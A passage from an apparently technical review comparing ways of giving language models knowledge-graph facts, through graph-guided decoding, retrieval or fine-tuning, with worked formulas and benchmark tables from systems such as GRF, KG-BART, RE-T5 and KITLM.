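2. It collects their neighbours in the graph, then the neighbours of those, keeping the 100 best-connected concepts each time. The resulting sub-graph has about 200 concepts and 1,100 to 1,300 triples.
3. A small graph network computes a vector for each concept from its neighbours and relations.
4. Before each word, GRF scores every concept in the sub-graph.
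5. A gate decides how far to rely on those scores and how far on GPT-2's ordinary prediction.

Concepts from the input start with a score of 1. Every other concept v gets its score from the concepts u that link to it:

score(v) = max over links of [γ · score(u) + relevance(u, r, v)]

The relevance, between 0 and 1, measures how well the triple (u, r, v) fits what GPT-2 is about to write, so it changes from word to word. The constant γ, set to 0.5, controls how much of a score carries over to the next step.

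Suppose the input mentions a telephone, which links to "communication" with relevance 0.8, which in turn links to "message" with relevance 0.9. "Communication" scores 0.5 × 1 + 0.8 = 1.3, and "message" scores 0.5 × 1.3 + 0.9 = 1.55. GRF turns the scores into probabilities and mixes them with GPT-2's:

P(word) = g · P_graph(word) + (1 − g) · P_GPT-2(word)

If the graph gives "message" a probability of 0.4, GPT-2 gives it 0.01 and the gate g is 0.6, the combined probability is 0.24. The model can therefore copy a word from the graph that GPT-2 alone would almost never choose.

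| Task and metric | Fine-tuned GPT-2 | GRF |
|---|---|---|
| Abductive writing, BLEU-4 | 9.80 | 11.62 |
| Abductive writing, CIDEr | 57.52 | 63.76 |
| Explanations, BLEU-4 | 15.63 | 17.19 |
| Explanations, CIDEr | 77.09 | 81.71 |
| Story endings, distinct-2 | 0.304 | 0.378 |

On abductive writing and explanations, these gains are much larger than the differences commonsense training made to the same GPT-2. On story endings, that training alone produced about two-thirds of the gain in distinct-2. Without the word-by-word scoring, BLEU-4 on abductive writing fell to 10.67, so the scoring accounts for about half of the gain. When asked why a family went on a cruise one summer and to the beach every summer after that, GRF wrote that they "got seasick on the cruise". Both copies of GPT-2 wrote only that the family was on the beach.

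GRF uses only single-word concepts, so it can't use a triple like (cross street, Causes, accident). ATOMIC would be nearly useless to it, since most ATOMIC entries are phrases.

### KG-BART: building the graph into the model

*KG-BART* (Liu, Wan and colleagues, 2020) added ConceptNet to BART's encoder and decoder for CommonGen, the task of writing a sentence from a few given words. A separate method first assigns a fixed vector to each relevant concept and relation. Extra layers in the encoder merge the tokens of each concept into one vector, let the concepts attend to one another according to their relations, and pass the result back to the tokens. The decoder also receives related adjectives and adverbs. For example, "snowy" would rank above "flat" for the input "ski", "skier" and "mountain".

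KG-BART scored 30.9 on BLEU-4, against 26.3 for BART, and judges rated its sentences 4.27 out of 5, against 4.02 for BART's. But KG-BART also had an extra training stage in which it restored masked concepts. Without that stage, it scored 27.9 on BLEU-4, so about two-thirds of the gain depended on further training of the weights, which keeping the triples outside the weights is meant to avoid.

### RE-T5: retrieving sentences instead of triples

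RE-T5, the system in *Retrieval Enhanced Model for Commonsense Generation* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2021), searches a collection of image and video captions and other short sentences for those that contain at least two of the given words. A BERT model, trained to distinguish the right sentence for a set of words from a random one, ranks the results. T5 then receives the given words followed by the three top-ranked sentences. The system uses no graph when generating text and leaves T5's architecture unchanged.

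Given the words "trailer", "shirt", "side", "sit" and "road", plain T5 wrote "A man sits on the side of a trailer and a shirt." RE-T5 wrote about a man in a white shirt who "sits on the side of a trailer on the road".

The main metric on CommonGen is SPICE, which compares the objects, attributes and relations in a sentence with those in the references:

| Model | Added knowledge | SPICE |
|---|---|---|
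| BART | None | 30.6 |
| T5-base, run by Wang and colleagues | None | 30.8 |
| EKI-BART | Retrieved sentences | 32.4 |
| KG-BART | ConceptNet | 32.7 |
| CALM (T5-base) | Extra training on ordinary sentences | 33.0 |
| RE-T5 (T5-base) | Retrieved sentences and extra training | 34.3 |

Measured against a newer set of references, RE-T5 scored 40.9 on BLEU-4 and KG-BART scored 33.9. RE-T5 was also trained further on 500,000 sentences, but this mattered less than it did for KG-BART. Retrieval with simple word matching alone raised T5's SPICE score from 30.8 to 33.6, and the extra training added only 0.3.

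CommonGen suits this method unusually well. Its designers built part of it from captions, and Wang and colleagues chose their collection to resemble it. Outputting a retrieved sentence unchanged already scored 29.6. A story generator would rarely find a sentence that close to what it needs to write next.

### OK-Transformer

Cui and Chen proposed OK-Transformer as an alternative to continued training on ATOMIC. It uses one copy of BERT to encode each matching ATOMIC sentence and feeds a weighted combination of the encodings, layer by layer, into a second copy that reads the input text. This raised BERT's accuracy on the inference test RTE from 71.4% to 73.7%, whereas continued training had lowered it.

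### Retrieved triples against trained triples

The most direct comparison for T5 is a 2023 study by Agarwal and colleagues, who trained T5-large on a graph of aviation accidents and also retrieved triples from it. Their retrieval system, KITLM, writes every triple as text, finds the ones closest to the question, and fine-tunes T5 to answer with those triples in its input. For questions that need several facts, it adds the triples it has found to the question and searches again, discarding any triple that doesn't mention an entity found so far.

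| Method | Aviation, one-hop | Aviation, two-hop | Films, one-hop | Films, two-hop | Films, three-hop |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain T5-large | 52.9 | 41.6 | 24.5 | 32.7 | 42.3 |
| Triples trained in, best version | 56.8 | 42.1 | 71.5 | 33.6 | 43.4 |
| Triples retrieved | 86.1 | 43.5 | 91.3 | 71.2 | 71.6 |

Retrieval did best on every set of questions. Its lead was widest on two-hop film questions, which need two facts and which triple training had hardly helped. On two-hop aviation questions, the gain was small enough to be chance. The comparison also favours retrieval, because the questions name their entities exactly as the graph does, in square brackets, so the filter can hardly miss them. Stories don't mark entities this way.

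In 2026, Klila and colleagues compared the two approaches on one medical graph. For retrieval, they searched the graph for entries similar to the question, followed links from those entries, and put the resulting triples into the prompt of Llama 3 8B. Accuracy rose from 51.2% to 54.4% on PubMedQA and from 75.0% to 80.0% on BioASQ, two sets of medical questions. Training BERT on the graph raised its scores by almost the same amount, 2.3 and 5.0 points. Klila and colleagues emphasise that Llama with retrieval beat the trained models, but Llama is much larger than BERT and started with higher scores on both tests.

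*Fine-Tuning vs. RAG for Multi-Hop Question Answering with Novel Knowledge* (Yang, Song and colleagues, 2026) compares fine-tuning and retrieval on the same models, using plain text rather than triples. It tests three 7-billion-parameter models on multiple-choice questions about events of 2024, which none of them had seen in pretraining. Guessing would score 25%.

| Model | Original | LoRA on raw text | Retrieved text | LoRA on questions and answers |
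|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B | 27.6 | 32.0 | 65.4 | 81.3 |
| Llama-2-7B | 27.8 | 32.9 | 67.2 | 83.2 |
| Llama-2-7B-Instruct | 32.6 | 39.2 | 75.3 | 88.4 |

The raw-text result probably underestimates how well training works. Yang and colleagues applied LoRA only to the attention layers, where Kaplan and colleagues found that a model learns almost no new facts, and used a learning rate of 0.00001, which is low for LoRA. The question-and-answer result probably overestimates it, because the training and test questions came from the same passages and the model only had to pick one of four options. Practice with the format may explain part of the lead, and training a model to choose an option does not teach it to write.

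A model can also use facts more flexibly when they are in the prompt than when it is fine-tuned on them. *On the generalization of language models from in-context learning and finetuning* (2025) cites the finding that a model fine-tuned on "B's mother is A" can't say who A's son is. The paper's remedy is to have a model write out statements that follow from the training facts, then train on those too. For triples, that would mean adding at least the reverse of each one.

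### Using a fine-tuned model as the source

Retrieval usually draws on a graph or a text collection, but the source can also be a fine-tuned model. In *SFT-as-Context Mitigates Forgetting in Supervised Fine-Tuning*, Tang, Hua and colleagues (2026) keep both the original model and its fine-tuned version. The fine-tuned version answers the query first. The original model then writes the final reply, given the query, that answer, and an instruction to treat the answer as helpful unless it contains concrete errors. The method needs no training and no access to the weights.

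The tests covered 19 pairs of models, fine-tuned for mathematics, programming or estimating the nutrients in a meal. Fine-tuning lowered scores on general abilities by 33.2 points on average. The combination recovered 94.2% of that loss and kept 92.0% of the gains from fine-tuning.

| Test | Original | Fine-tuned | Combined |
|---|---|---|---|
| Competition mathematics (AIME 2024) | 11.3 | 56.0 | 53.8 |
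| Programming (LiveCodeBench) | 20.1 | 55.5 | 53.4 |
| Following instructions, mathematics models | 71.3 | 52.7 | 69.8 |
| Questions in a conversation, programming models | 95.9 | 62.2 | 93.1 |
| Replying in the user's language, nutrition models | 77.3 | 1.9 | 73.7 |
| Noticing that an input isn't about food | 98.8 | 22.6 | 98.0 |

Having a second attempt at the answer doesn't explain the result. When the original model received its own first answer instead, its average error on nutrients stayed at 36.6, compared with 18.4 for the combination.

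Tang and colleagues also give a mathematical argument for why the original model keeps its general abilities. If reading the fine-tuned answer removes at most a share ρ of the probability that the original model gives to each kind of response, its error on unrelated queries grows by at most −log(1 − ρ), or about 0.11 for ρ = 0.1. It is an assumption that ρ is small in practice, but one measurement is consistent with it. The original model gave 37% of its attention to the fine-tuned answer when the query was about food and 15% when it wasn't.

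A triple-trained model could suggest what a character probably wants or does next, and the original model could write the story, so it wouldn't matter if the triple-trained model had forgotten how to write. Nobody has tried this with triples. The original model would have to follow instructions, which plain T5 can't do. Ji and colleagues cite an older, similar attempt in which GPT-2 received COMET's inferences as extra text during fine-tuning. It scored 2.73 on BLEU-4 for abductive writing, far below their own plain GPT-2. The figure comes from another team's outputs, so different settings may explain much of the gap.

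### Choosing between retrieval and training

Retrieval fails when the search finds nothing or the wrong thing. Cui and Chen matched ATOMIC entries to short stretches of the input and found at least one match for 72% of RTE examples but only 25% of the film reviews in SST-2. Their model, OK-Transformer, still raised accuracy on the reviews from BERT's 91.97% to 93.69%, which removes about 15 of BERT's 70 errors. If errors were spread evenly, only about 17 of them would be in reviews with a match. The retrieved entries would have had to correct nearly all of those to explain the whole gain, so some of it probably came from the larger network.

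Searching by meaning finds more matches than searching by wording. The simplest current design turns the question and every triple into vectors and puts the triples most similar to the question into the prompt. *Knowledge-Graph Based Augmentation versus Retrieval Augmented Generation for Cultural-Related Question Answering* (2026) uses this design as a baseline. *Beyond Explicit Edges* (2026) points out that systems of this kind cannot find facts that are missing from the graph.

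Retrieved triples can also be relevant to a question without being evidence for the answer. In an example from Klila and colleagues, Llama first said that the drug ibudilast is not effective for multiple sclerosis, and retrieval corrected its answer to yes. But the retrieved path links the drug to the disease only because both appear in a terminology list. Being on the same list is no reason to think the drug works, and the same kind of path could just as easily lead to a wrong answer.

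Retrieval adds computation every time the model is used, whereas training takes a lot of computation but happens once. In Cui and Chen's RTE data, examples with a match had an average of 123 matching sentences of about 18 tokens each. The total of about 2,200 tokens is more than four times what BERT can read at once, so OK-Transformer encodes each sentence separately. Cui and Chen skipped MNLI, a much larger test, because of the computation required. Newer models accept far longer prompts, but longer prompts still take more computation, and a few well-chosen triples are better than a hundred loose matches. KITLM used five for its one-hop questions. Combining a fine-tuned model with its original also adds computation, because both models must run for every reply.

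Retrieval has its clearest advantage in updating. *PrimeKG-CL* (2026) compares two versions of a biomedical graph. About 11% of the 1.62 million triples in the first version's test set were gone by the second, and the second version's test set added 1.16 million. Deleting a triple from a graph is easy, and *Walk&Retrieve* (2025) describes a search index in which only the entries involving changed facts need recomputing. A model trained on the old graph would have to forget about 11% of its facts and keep the rest, and none of the safeguards against forgetting can do that.

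For a factual system whose graph changes, then, retrieval is the better default. Training on triples still makes sense in a few situations:

- **Retrieval isn't possible.** The model may have to run on a device with no room for a graph and a search index, or reply too quickly for a search.
- **The graph is small, fixed and in constant use.** A thousand triples at ten tokens each would fit into a modern prompt, but a busy system would process those 10,000 tokens on every request. An adapter could hold the same facts with no extra text.
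- **The aim is a general sense of everyday life.** A story about driving in the snow draws on many loose associations and seldom on one particular triple, so there may be nothing specific to look up. The best results for triple training, in Guan and colleagues' stories, are of this kind.
- **Completing triples is the goal.** A model like COMET has to predict facts that the graph doesn't contain yet, so looking them up is impossible, and forgetting does little harm.

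Even for completing triples, training a model can be combined with supplying facts in its input. *Enhancing Knowledge Graph Completion with Entity Neighborhood and Relation Context* (2025) trains a generative model to output the missing entity of a triple, given the incomplete triple along with related facts from the graph.
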